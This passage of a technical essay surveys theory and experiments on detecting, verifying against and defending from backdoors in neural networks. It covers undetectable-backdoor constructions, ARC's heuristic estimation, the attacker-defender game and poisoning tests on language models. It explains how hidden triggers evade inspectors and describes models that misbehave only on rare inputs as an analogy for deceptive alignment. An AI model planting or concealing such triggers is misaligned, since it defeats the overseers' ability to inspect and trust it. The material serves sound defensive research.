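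Such signs very probably exist in a clean network that is wide enough. By the estimates from the statistical construction, some choice of signs should make *v* shorter than 10⁻⁸ in a network with 100 inputs and 4,001 units. For a key of length 20, the product is then below 10⁻⁶. If each inner product may differ from a half-integer by up to a millionth, the errors add up to at most 0.004, so the proof still holds by a wide margin.

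Finding the signs is the collision problem from the statistical construction with the weight matrix transposed, so no efficient algorithm can do it if lattice problems are hard. An honest trainer can avoid the search by choosing the signs first and then drawing weights that nearly cancel, just as a dishonest trainer plants a collision. This slightly alters the distribution of the weights. The trainer can thus use the technique that hides one kind of backdoor to prove that another kind is absent, though the proof does not make the network robust against other attacks.

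### What current verifiers prove

The tools that enter the annual verification competition mostly prove robustness around one input at a time, or a similar property of a small region. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won every year from 2021 to 2025. It calculates the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer, and splits the problem into cases when the ranges are too wide to show whether the property holds.

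For example, let *x* lie between −1 and 1, and let a network output ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Each term ranges from 0 to 1, so the simple calculation shows only that the output is at most 2. If the tool considers positive and negative *x* separately, one term is zero in each case, and the tool can prove the true maximum of 1. Each unit that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so the running time may grow exponentially with the number of such units.

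The difficulty of a proof depends less on the size of the network than on the number of units whose state the tool cannot determine in advance. The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, a standard test case, uses networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units, and tools can prove properties of large regions of their input space. The 2022 competition also included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Some of the properties to be proved for it allowed only a single pixel to change, while others allowed the whole picture to change, and proofs become harder as more pixels may vary.

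These successes on ordinary networks do not contradict the theorems, because each theorem covers only particular training procedures. An efficient, sound verifier would nearly always have to decline to certify honestly obfuscated networks. But suppose that such a verifier certifies 70% of the networks from an ordinary training procedure for changes up to ε around *x*₀. By the inequality, it then detects every backdoor with triggers within ε of *x*₀ with an advantage of at least 0.7, so no such backdoor is white-box undetectable for that procedure.

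However, a proof can exclude a backdoor's shift only if it certifies a large enough distance. In the earlier example with a million coordinates, the Fourier key changes 100 coordinates by about 2 each on average. Proofs for image classifiers usually allow every pixel to change by only a few grey levels, a small fraction of the full range, so they would not exclude such a shift.

Rounding errors can also make a verifier unsound in practice. In that case *s* is no longer zero, and a certificate rules out less than the inequality implies.

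A client who can choose the training procedure can demand a network that a sound verifier certifies at the inputs and distances that matter to her, and reject any other, so she does not have to certify arbitrary networks. An honest trainer can meet this demand by training networks that are easy to verify, though they may be less accurate. Any network that passes, even one from a dishonest trainer, has no triggers within the certified distance of those inputs.

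## What do they rule out for estimates of a network's behaviour?

If clean and backdoored networks differ in some quantity and the backdoor is white-box undetectable, an efficient estimator that is nearly always right about that quantity for clean networks is nearly always wrong for backdoored ones. The estimator behind an estimate-based certificate always returns a number, so a backdoor that defeats it makes that number wrong, whereas a sound verifier can return no answer when it cannot find a proof. Many useful averages barely differ between clean and backdoored networks, and estimating those remains possible.

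### How an estimator reaches a number

Christiano and colleagues, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also apply their presumption of independence to a small circuit with three input bits. Two AND gates feed a final gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one of them does. If the inputs to every gate were independent, each AND gate would output 1 with probability 3/8, and the circuit would output 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. But the two AND gates share an input, so they tend to agree. Accounting for this lowers the estimate, and checking all eight possible inputs gives the true value, 25%.

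Christiano and colleagues want their heuristic estimator to behave like an ordinary average. The estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, a proof should count as an argument, and irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all their requirements. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

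ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains why the group prefers such guesses to proofs. A proof has to bound every way in which a network's parts might interact, even if most interactions hardly matter, and every bound loosens the result. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others had proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer, and their shorter proofs gave weaker bounds. ARC approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy.

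### Surprise accounting

ARC measures the quality of an explanation by its total surprise in bits, and a lower total is better. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a fair coin that lands heads carries one. The total is the surprise from the features that had to coincide for the explanation to work, plus the surprise that remains once we have the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs and two halves of seven gates each, joined by a final OR gate. It outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads.

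| What someone has noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE on three of its four possible inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last observation makes it clear that one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other, so one of them is always TRUE. ARC had built the circuit this way, so it had no reason to expect a better explanation. More generally, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is probably nothing left to explain.

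Surprise accounting can score an existing explanation of an undetectable backdoor, but it cannot be used to discover that the backdoor exists. It starts from behaviour that looks surprising, and a backdoored network looks no more surprising than a clean one to an efficient observer.

### Right about one kind, wrong about the other

Some quantities are below a threshold for clean networks and above it for backdoored ones. For the obfuscated networks of Kalavasis and colleagues, one example is the share of ordinary loan applications whose outcome a tiny change can reverse. In a backdoored network, this share is 100%. In a clean network whose output changes slowly with its input, only borderline applications count, which might be fewer than 5%, so a threshold of 50% separates the two kinds of network.

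Suppose that an efficient estimator reads a network's full description. Let *a* be the probability that its estimate for a clean network falls below the threshold, and *b* the probability that its estimate for a backdoored network does not. These are its chances of being on the right side in the two cases. Like a certifier, the estimator doubles as a detector if an inspector raises the alarm whenever the estimate reaches the threshold. This gives an advantage of at least *b* − (1 − *a*). If no efficient inspector has an advantage above δ, then

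*a* + *b* ≤ 1 + δ.

For a white-box undetectable backdoor, δ is negligible, so an estimator that is right about 99% of clean networks is wrong about roughly 99% of backdoored ones. Tossing a coin without looking at the network gives *a* = *b* = 0.5, which adds up to roughly the same total.

A sound verifier in the same position would certify almost no networks, clean or backdoored. The client would learn nothing about her network, but she would know she had no certificate. An estimator gives her the same reassuring number for a backdoored network as for a clean one. Adding an error margin computed from the same description does not solve this problem, because the margin is just as narrow for backdoored networks.

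The estimator can hedge only by ignoring the network. Suppose the quantity is 1 for backdoored networks and 0 for clean ones, and 10% of networks have backdoors. An estimator that always answers 0.1 has an average squared error of 0.09, and no efficient estimator can do noticeably better. Its answers are right on average only because the share of backdoored networks was known in advance. It also meets the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, since no efficient algorithm can tell which networks it underestimates.

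The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in *Theory and AI Alignment* that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa have pointed out technical issues in the 2022 backdoor paper, but he does not describe them. The inequality does not depend on that paper's constructions, because it holds for any white-box undetectable backdoor, including the ones in obfuscated networks.

### The key as an argument

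The lock that Kalavasis and colleagues add to their networks shows how a reasonable estimate goes wrong. The circuit stores a string *t*, and the lock opens only for a seed that a pseudorandom generator turns into *t*. Suppose seeds have 128 bits and *t* has 256. Does any seed produce *t*?

With no further information, an estimator would treat the generator's outputs as random. There are 2¹²⁸ seeds, and each produces *t* with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the probability that at least one of them does is about 2⁻¹²⁸, or 3 × 10⁻³⁹. This estimate is very accurate if *t* is random, but if a dishonest trainer computed *t* from a seed, the right answer is 1 and the estimate is almost as wrong as possible. In terms of the inequality, *a* is almost exactly 1 and *b* is 0.

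Christiano and colleagues reason in the same way about SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. A given input produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, and there are 2²⁵⁶ inputs of 256 bits, so they estimate that at least one of them produces all zeros with probability 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. They add that an argument changing this estimate by as much as 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis.

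For the lock, the seed is such an argument. Anyone who has it can run the generator once and confirm that the result is *t*, which raises the estimate from 3 × 10⁻³⁹ to 1. The estimator works as intended both before and after this revision. Without the seed, though, the estimate stays at the lower value, and no efficient algorithm can find the seed in the finished network. The trainer has no reason to reveal it.

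The client also can't simply ask the trainer for helpful arguments. A valid proof is equally good whoever supplies it, but a heuristic argument can be correct and still make an estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues give the example of three unknown numbers, each either 1 or −1, whose sum is estimated as 0 by default. A proof that the first number is 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if the other two are −1, the true sum is −1 and the original estimate was closer. Someone who knows all three numbers and wants a high estimate can reveal only the first. Christiano and colleagues expect that people who look for misleading arguments will usually find some.

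### Averages over ordinary inputs

The inequality does not restrict estimates of a quantity that is nearly the same for both kinds of network, such as the rate at which a network approves ordinary applications. If a backdoor changes the outcome only on triggers, and triggers make up a share *p* of ordinary applications, the backdoor changes the approval rate by at most *p*.

Undetectability even guarantees that estimates of such averages stay accurate for backdoored networks. Suppose an estimator gets the approval rate right to within 1 percentage point for 99% of clean networks. An inspector can check its answer by running the network on a large random sample of applications, which almost always gives the rate to within, say, 0.1 points. If the estimate and the sample rate differed by more than 1.1 points noticeably more often for backdoored networks than for clean ones, the inspector could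 detect the backdoor. The estimate must therefore be right to within 1.2 points for about 99% of backdoored networks too.

This guarantee covers only averages that a client could have measured by sampling. For events too rare to sample, the accuracy has to come from the estimator's reasoning.

That reasoning can be sound and still leave the client exposed. Suppose that a signature check compares 128 bits, all of which must match. If each bit independently has a 1/2 chance of matching, a random input passes with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. For a secure signature scheme of this kind, that estimate is accurate, and the probability is far too small to measure by sampling. A bank that received a trillion random applications could expect about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ of them to pass. But Snoogle's customers do not send random applications, and an application that Snoogle has signed passes every time.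 The estimate is still correct, because it covers only random inputs.

The client would need an estimate for applications made with the key, but without the key she cannot generate typical examples or describe how they differ from other applications.

Most of ARC's recent concrete results concern averages over ordinary inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes ARC's "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that for every network architecture and every level of precision, some *mechanistic* estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. An estimator is mechanistic if it doesn't rely on the assumption that a network's unexamined behaviour resembles its examined behaviour.

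The overview illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, each scored 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise. If the scores of 1,000 of these numbers add up to 20, sampling would estimate the average score of all the numbers as 20/1,000, or 0.02. A mechanistic estimator instead presumes that the other scores are unrelated to these 1,000 and average zero, so it divides 20 by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000002.

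ARC has a mechanistic algorithm that estimates a fully connected network's average output over normally distributed inputs. It computes summaries of each layer's values, such as their mean and variance, from the previous layer's summaries. For most random weights, it is more efficient than sampling. ARC has launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for these networks.

Trained networks are harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest has only 1,408 parameters, but ARC considers the collection a challenging test for attempts to explain networks completely.

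### Failures that search cannot find

ARC's main argument for estimating very small probabilities is that searching for failures can miss them. Developers often reduce bad behaviour by finding an input that causes it and training the model to respond differently, which works only if they can find such an input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) proposes estimating the probability that a model misbehaves on a random input. Developers could then train the model to lower this probability without finding an input that causes the misbehaviour.

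A very low probability of bad behaviour can still matter, because inputs change over time. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Inputs that trigger this detection may be extremely rare during testing, but they will be common in 2032.

Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a small transformer would produce a target *token* (a word or part of a word) on inputs from a given distribution. One approach, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from a distribution skewed towards the target and then corrects for the skew. Another, *activation extrapolation*, models the transformer's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to rare outputs. Both did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did best, even though activation extrapolation is closer to ARC's ideas.

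Backdoors might reverse this ranking. Importance sampling works only if it samples some inputs that cause the rare output, and for the signature-based backdoor this would require forging a signature. A method that multiplies probabilities through the network doesn't require such an input, as the 128-bit check shows, but it works in that example only because the check is visible in the network.

When the backdoor is white-box undetectable, the inequality also applies to tiny probabilities. A random input activates a backdoor with probability zero in an honestly obfuscated network and with a tiny positive probability in a backdoored one. An efficient estimator precise enough to distinguish the two would detect the backdoor, so no such estimator exists for finished networks of this kind.

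### Building explanations during training

ARC accepts in its overview that analysing a finished model is hopeless in the worst case if someone can obfuscate its weights.

ARC proposes monitoring the network as it trains. Whenever training adds new structure to the weights, a program would record it as an argument for the estimator to use. The estimator would use these arguments to estimate how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, and developers would train the model to lower that estimate. Surprise accounting would guide the search for arguments, with a second optimisation process adjusting the explanation to minimise its total surprise. ARC expects that the two processes must run in parallel to account for how training shaped the model, including any backdoors.

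The plan also relies on the "no-coincidence principle", a conjecture that every striking property of a circuit has a short explanation. Aaronson is sceptical and thinks such properties may often hold for reasons nobody can decipher.

The inequality does not rule this plan out, because it applies only to estimators that are given just the finished network. A trainer who installs the lock must first pick a seed, and anyone who watches this step learns the argument that corrects the estimate.

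But to catch tampering in the Fourier construction, the monitoring must also cover the source of the random numbers. The only dishonest step is the first draw of random weights, and a complete record of everything after it is indistinguishable from an honest record.

A client who receives a finished network from Snoogle has no such access, so the plan mainly suits developers who train their own networks and worry about what training might produce. But David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, points out that such a developer might build its new model on one it trained years earlier, before anyone was monitoring the training. As he understands ARC's position, this could make the plan unworkable.

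Records of training are also large. Eric Neyman of ARC has asked whether every training run has a short, efficiently computable digest that is as useful as the full record. Aaronson offers a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. Let *N* be the product of two large primes *p* and *q*, and let the training record be a very long whole number *x*. The finished model is the remainder of *b*ˣ on division by *N*, for some fixed number *b*. We may later want the remainder of *c*ˣ for another base *c*, which is easy to compute from *x*. The remainder of *x* on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) would do just as well, and it is far shorter than *x*.

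For instance, if *N* = 15, then (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 8. If *x* = 1,003, the digest is 3, so 7¹⁰⁰³ leaves the same remainder when divided by 15 as 7³ = 343, which is 13. When *N* is large, however, nobody knows how to compute this digest, or any other short digest that works, without factoring *N*. There may therefore be a useful summary of a training run that the person watching the run cannot produce. Aaronson notes that a quantum computer would defeat this example.

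### The dispute over ARC's plan

Matolcsi doubts that the plan can work even when nobody has used cryptography to hide anything. His main worry is that some regularities in a network have no explanation inside it. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and no analysis of the weights can explain it further. An estimator has to accept such regularities as given. But if it also accepts as given that the model behaves well whenever somebody asks it to, it will miss the deception it is supposed to reveal. Matolcsi does not see how to distinguish the regularities an estimator should accept from those it should not.

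*Low Probability Estimation* gives a numerical example. Suppose that a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in two out of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur with probability 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, 25 million times higher. The true probability depends on the people who write the prompts, and the network may contain no information about it. ARC holds that the estimate needs to be only as good as the model's own knowledge, but Matolcsi writes that after a year at ARC he still could not explain what that means. Even this standard would not help much with a planted backdoor, because the model need not contain any information about how often the key's owner will use the backdoor.

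His next objection is that a probability can be too small to train against. In an example he credits to Christiano, an AI system behaves well until it receives the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, so the system can recognise them without storing them in advance. If the factors have 1,024 bits each, a random number of that length is one of them with probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, which is close to the smallest number that standard double-precision arithmetic can store at full precision. Even if the estimate were perfect, training against it would have a tiny effect on the weights compared with other influences. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges the problem and has not proposed a solution.

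ARC also hopes to use its explanations to flag individual inputs that a model handles for an unusual reason. Matolcsi, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, expects this to produce many false alarms. If an AI system guards a diamond, for example, a burglar's unfamiliar drill might make an honest defence look abnormal. His former colleagues thought only something stranger would cause a false alarm. He admits that the disagreement is hard to state precisely without a working algorithm, and ARC has since put most of this work on hold.

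Hilton replied that the objections that worried him most were false alarms, vanishing probabilities and unexplainable regularities. He defended a more modest goal, a formal theory of heuristic arguments that researchers can convincingly apply to neural networks. He thinks such a theory would probably be useful for something, even if ARC's full plan fails. Matolcsi answered that even this goal requires a way to handle unexplainable regularities. Hilton later largely agreed, because any model worth worrying about learns from real-world data. He still expects the problem of unexplainable regularities to become much more concrete once researchers have a working notion of explanation, but he now thinks it is worth working on the problem and the notion at the same time.

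Matolcsi reports that ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, while he puts it at roughly zero. There is little evidence yet to settle this. ARC's overview says that the group does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

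## Can a trigger be recognised when it arrives?

A bank that cannot tell whether its network has a backdoor might still be able to spot a trigger among the applications it receives, because it only needs to judge one particular input rather than the whole network in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this task as a game between an attacker and a defender. It proves that a defender with unlimited computing power nearly always wins if the backdoor changes few enough inputs, but that an efficient defender can do no better than guess if the attacker may use arbitrary circuits.

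### What the input adds

Kalavasis and colleagues add a lock to their networks. Suppose an honest firm gives every network a version that no key opens, a dishonest firm uses a version that a secret seed opens, and neither obfuscates anything. No efficient inspector can tell the two locks apart until an input containing the seed arrives. Anyone who can read the network can then see the lock open.

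If an efficient defender cannot recognise a backdoored network when she also has its trigger, she cannot recognise it from the network alone, because any test that needs only the network would still work when she has both.

An arriving input can also simplify the search for a trigger. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers patches, which are triggers made of fixed pixel values that force a chosen label when written over a fixed region of any image. It proves that deciding in advance whether a ReLU network has *some* patch that works on *all* images is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, which most complexity theorists believe contains harder problems than NP does. An arriving image supplies the candidate patch, so the defender only has to look for an image on which that patch fails.

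### The game

The two players compete over a class of functions, such as all networks with a given architecture. Each function takes a string of *n* bits and outputs 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution *D* of inputs and an original function *h* from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger *x*\* from *D*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *g* from the same class. It must disagree with *h* on *x*\*, but on no more than a share ε of the inputs drawn from *D*.
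4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *h* with a fresh random input, or *g* with *x*\*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. She sees the function's full description and can draw as many random inputs from *D* as she has time for.

She wins if she accepts the ordinary pair or rejects the backdoored one, or if the attacker's *g* does not satisfy the rules. She cannot recognise the trigger from the input alone, because the trigger and the fresh input come from the same distribution.

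In the bank's case, Snoogle would choose an honest network, receive a customer's application drawn at random from the usual flow, and then alter the network to treat that application differently. The rules of this game exclude the signature-based backdoor, because a random application almost never carries a valid signature and *g* and *h* would therefore agree on it. A defence that wins the game may thus miss triggers that someone builds to fit a finished network.

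### Why chance picks the trigger

If the attacker could choose the trigger, she could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that the defender could then generally do no better than chance, because nothing marks either function as the original.

The order of the moves matters as well. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with functions that work like combination locks, each outputting 1 for exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. Suppose that *D* is uniform and the attacker sees *x*\* before choosing *h*. She can choose the lock that opens for *x*\* as *h*, and a lock that opens for some other random input as *g*. The two disagree on only two inputs, and the attacker has removed an existing backdoor instead of adding one. Whatever the coin toss, the defender receives a lock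 with a random combination and an unrelated random input, so the defender wins only half the time.

If the attacker must commit to *h* first, the same class is easy to defend. A random *x*\* almost certainly does not open *h*, so *g* must be the lock that opens for *x*\*. The defender rejects any input that opens the lock, and errs with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

### How varied the class is

In general, the defender's chances depend on how freely functions in the class can vary. The *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension* measures this as the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can give every possible combination of answers. Functions that output 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it have VC dimension 1, because they can give either answer on a single number but cannot answer 1 on 3 and 0 on 7. Functions that output 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it have VC dimension 2, because they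 can give any answers on two numbers but cannot answer 1, 0, 1 on three numbers in increasing order. For neural networks, according to ARC, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class of VC dimension *d*, the best possible defence wins with a probability between

1 − 15*d*ε and 1 − (*d* − 1)ε/2,

except that it never falls below 1/2, which guessing achieves. The defender's success therefore approaches certainty exactly when ε is small compared with 1/*d*.

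The upper limit comes from a simple attack. The attacker finds *d* inputs on which functions in the class can give every combination of answers. She gives *d* − 1 of them probability ε each, puts the remaining probability on the last one, and chooses the answers on the *d* − 1 inputs at random. If the randomly drawn trigger is one of these *d* − 1 inputs, she flips the answer there. Every combination of answers is equally likely before and after the flip, so the defender can only guess. If the last input is drawn, the attacker has no valid move.

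### Retraining and voting

If the defender knew what the original function *h* outputs on a suspicious input, she could compare that with the output of *g*, the function she received, and reject the input if they differed. She doesn't have *h*, but she can approximate it because *g* agrees with *h* on nearly all random inputs. She draws random examples, labels them with *g*, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the answer on the suspicious input. She repeats this many times with fresh examples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the vote differs from *g*'s output.

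Suppose *d* is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The proof then uses 200,000 examples per round. If their labels are right, an algorithm by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth errs on a random input with probability at most 0.5%. More examples would improve the prediction, but they would also be more likely to include an input on which *g* and *h* disagree. With 200,000 examples, this happens in at most 20% of rounds.

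That is too often for the defender to rely on one round, so she votes over 2,000 rounds. The chance that a quarter or more of them contain such an input is below 0.005%. After accounting for all the possible errors, she wins at least 98.5% of games. If ε were one in a thousand instead, no defender could win more than 50.05% of games against the attack described above.

The random choice of trigger matters here too, because the learning algorithm's low error rate is an average over random inputs. An attacker who could choose the trigger might choose one on which the algorithm fails.

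For a large network with a VC dimension of a billion, the guarantee reaches 99% only if ε is below about 7 × 10⁻¹³, and each round then needs about 300 billion examples. A backdoor that changes the network's output on one input in 2¹⁰⁰ easily meets the condition on ε, but the retraining would take a great deal of computation. ARC notes that bounds based on VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks, and that the defence will work better than they suggest if learning does so in practice.

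Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method that needs no retraining. The defender picks a random function from the class, strongly favouring those close to the one she received, and rejects the input if the two functions disagree on it. In the version they analyse, the probability of picking a function falls by a factor of *e* for every additional ε of disagreement. Since *g* and *h* differ by at most ε, replacing one with the other changes the probability of picking any function by a factor of at most *e*², or about 7.4, which limits the effect of the attacker's change. The error bound is a logarithmic factor worse than for voting. They consider this method more promising in practice, because it needs only one random pick and the defender might approximate it by slightly perturbing the network's weights.

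### When the defender must be efficient

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's algorithm takes exponential time, so the theorem does not show that an efficient defender can win. For some classes, the defender can use a faster algorithm. A class is *efficiently PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct", a notion Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984) if an efficient algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a good approximation to that function. Christiano and colleagues prove that every such class is efficiently defendable, meaning that an efficient defender can win as often as she likes as long as ε is below some inverse polynomial. She uses the same vote with the faster algorithm.

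A class can be defendable without being learnable. Take 2ⁿ random functions on *n* bits. Almost certainly, every pair differs on about half of all inputs, so under the uniform distribution the attacker has no valid *g* and the defender can accept everything. Yet no efficient algorithm can learn a random function from examples. In a less trivial variant, each function's description also sets its output on one input separately. The attacker can plant a backdoor there, but the defender only has to check whether her input is that one. Random functions are too large to write down efficiently, so the proof gives every algorithm access to a shared random table. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions would work too.

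### Why circuits defeat every efficient defence

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. The attack uses a *puncturable pseudorandom function*. A pseudorandom function uses a short key to assign an answer to every input, and the answers look like independent coin tosses to anyone without the key. Puncturing the key at an input *x*\* produces a new key that gives the same answers on every other input, but the answer on *x*\* looks random even to someone who has the punctured key.

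One can build such a function from a binary tree of seeds. A pseudorandom generator turns the seed at the top into two seeds, each of those into two more, and so on. The bits of the input give the path down the tree, and the seed at the end determines the output. With three-bit inputs, one punctures the key at 010 by handing over only the seeds at 1, 00 and 011, which lead to the other seven inputs but not to 010.

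The attacker makes *D* uniform and lets *h* be an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with a secret key. After *x*\* is drawn at random, she builds a second circuit that stores the wrong answer for *x*\* and uses the punctured key for every other input. She obfuscates this circuit to get *g*. The functions *g* and *h* disagree only on *x*\*, one of the 2ⁿ inputs.

The proof starts with the ordinary pair, *h* with a fresh random input, and turns it into the backdoored pair in three steps. An efficient defender cannot notice any of them:

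1. Replace the fresh input with *x*\*. The attacker fixed *h* before chance drew *x*\*, so *x*\* is just another random input.
2. Replace *h* with the obfuscated form of a circuit that uses the punctured key and stores the *right* answer for *x*\*. The two underlying circuits agree on every input, and the attacker can pad them to the same size, so obfuscation hides the change even from someone who knows *x*\*.
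3. Replace the stored answer with the wrong one. With only the punctured key, the right answer looks like a coin toss, and so does its opposite. If a defender noticed this change, anyone with *x*\* and the punctured key could use her method to tell the right answer from a random bit.

An efficient defender therefore wins with probability at most negligibly above 1/2. She is limited only by computing power, because with unlimited time the retraining defence would fail with probability below 10⁻³¹ for 128-bit inputs and circuits whose descriptions take a million bits. Since neural networks can compute anything that circuits can, no efficient defence works for all networks of polynomial size, though one may work for a narrower class.

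A defender who had the original key could easily win the game by computing the right answer on her input and comparing it with the model's output. For this reason, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) suggests examining the training data and the model during training, when a backdoor enters the model. ARC proposes studying versions of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation or the attacker has a limited computing budget.

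### Attackers who control only the labels

In the circuit proof, the attacker writes the backdoored function directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that the proof's obstacle to recognising triggers does not arise when the rule separating triggers from other inputs enters training only through the labels of the examples. Training then has to learn the rule, so the training procedure is an efficient learning algorithm for it. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to learn the rule. If a rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way.

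Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 whole numbers below 1,024 as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the backdoored models followed it on new inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recognised triggers with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both accuracies were about 50%, no better than guessing, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples. Lists this short do not make the rule cryptographically hard, so the experiment shows a limit of ordinary training.

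The argument depends on the defender having labelled examples of triggers, which the bank lacks. Kaneko also tried generating such examples with an existing tool that searches a model for triggers. When a rule required up to eight strings to appear together, the defender reached 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples, but it usually failed when the rule required ten.

### Reading a decision tree

Sometimes a defender can do better by looking at how a function reaches its answer than by learning the function. Christiano and colleagues show this for decision trees, which check one bit of the input at a time and branch on its value until they reach a leaf that gives the output. If a path checks *k* different bits, a uniformly random input follows it with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

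The defender runs the tree on the input she received, counts the different bits it checks, and rejects the input if the count reaches a threshold. For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and a target of 99%, the threshold is 17 bits. A random input reaches any particular leaf at that depth or deeper with probability below 10⁻⁵, and there are at most 1,000 such leaves, so she wrongly rejects an ordinary input less than 1% of the time.

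The defender catches triggers because the attacker can hide a rare exception only at the end of a long path. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that follows the same path as *x*\* in each tree. If these paths check *j* bits in the original tree and *k* in the backdoored one, such inputs make up at least 2^(−*j* − *k*) of the total. The rules allow the trees to disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so 2^(−*j* − *k*) can be at most ε. By the previous calculation, *j* is at most 16 in over 99% of games. In those games, if ε is below 10⁻¹⁰, *k* must be at least 18, so the defender rejects.

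This check takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no random examples. Nobody seems to know whether an efficient algorithm can learn such trees from uniformly random examples alone. Efficient methods exist if the learner can choose the inputs, as a defender who has the tree can, but these generally require running the tree many times. However, the proof covers only uniformly distributed inputs.

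### Shallow circuits

Christiano and colleagues call defences of this kind *mechanistic* and leave open whether efficient defence is possible for circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth, which are equivalent to Boolean formulas of polynomial size. Michael Kearns and Valiant proved that no efficient algorithm can learn this class if it is hard to compute cube roots modulo a product of two large primes. Under that assumption, an efficient defence would make the class a natural example of one that is defendable but not learnable. The impossibility proof for general circuits does not extend to this class, because an obfuscated circuit need not be shallow.

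One might try to extend the decision-tree check by running a formula on the input and looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. With four input bits, and with AND written as multiplication, it is

((*x*₁ OR *x*₄*x*₂)*x*₂ OR *x*₄*x*₃)*x*₃.

The circuit gives the same output as the much simpler formula *x*₄*x*₃ except on the input 1110. In the general version with *n* bits, the only trigger is a row of ones followed by a zero. Yet on random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, so no gate does anything unusual on the trigger.

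Rewriting the formula as *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ OR *x*₄*x*₃ makes the backdoor visible. In the general version, the first part of the rewritten formula is true for the trigger, but for only one random input in 2ⁿ⁻¹. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence for formulas might begin with such a rewrite, but they have no method that works for every formula. The question still appears to be open as of October 2026.

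## Can users be protected without finding the backdoor?

A client may be able to make a backdoor useless without knowing whether her model has one. She can change how she runs the delivered model, use it to build a clean one, or control how the provider trains the model.

### Averaging over noise

The method that Zamir compared to hand sanitizer is called *randomised smoothing*. The client makes many copies of an input *x*, adds normally distributed noise to every coordinate of each copy, runs the model *h* on the noisy copies, and averages the outputs. The noise radius σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate.

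In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues consider a model with *d* input coordinates and outputs between −1 and 1. They prove that the averaged model has two properties:

- Its outputs on any two inputs *x* and *x′* differ by at most *e*√2 · ‖*x* − *x′*‖/σ, or about 3.8 times the distance divided by σ.
- Its average error on ordinary inputs is at most 2*L*σ√*d* larger than the original model's. This assumes that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over some region, and that the right answer changes by at most *L* times the distance between two inputs.

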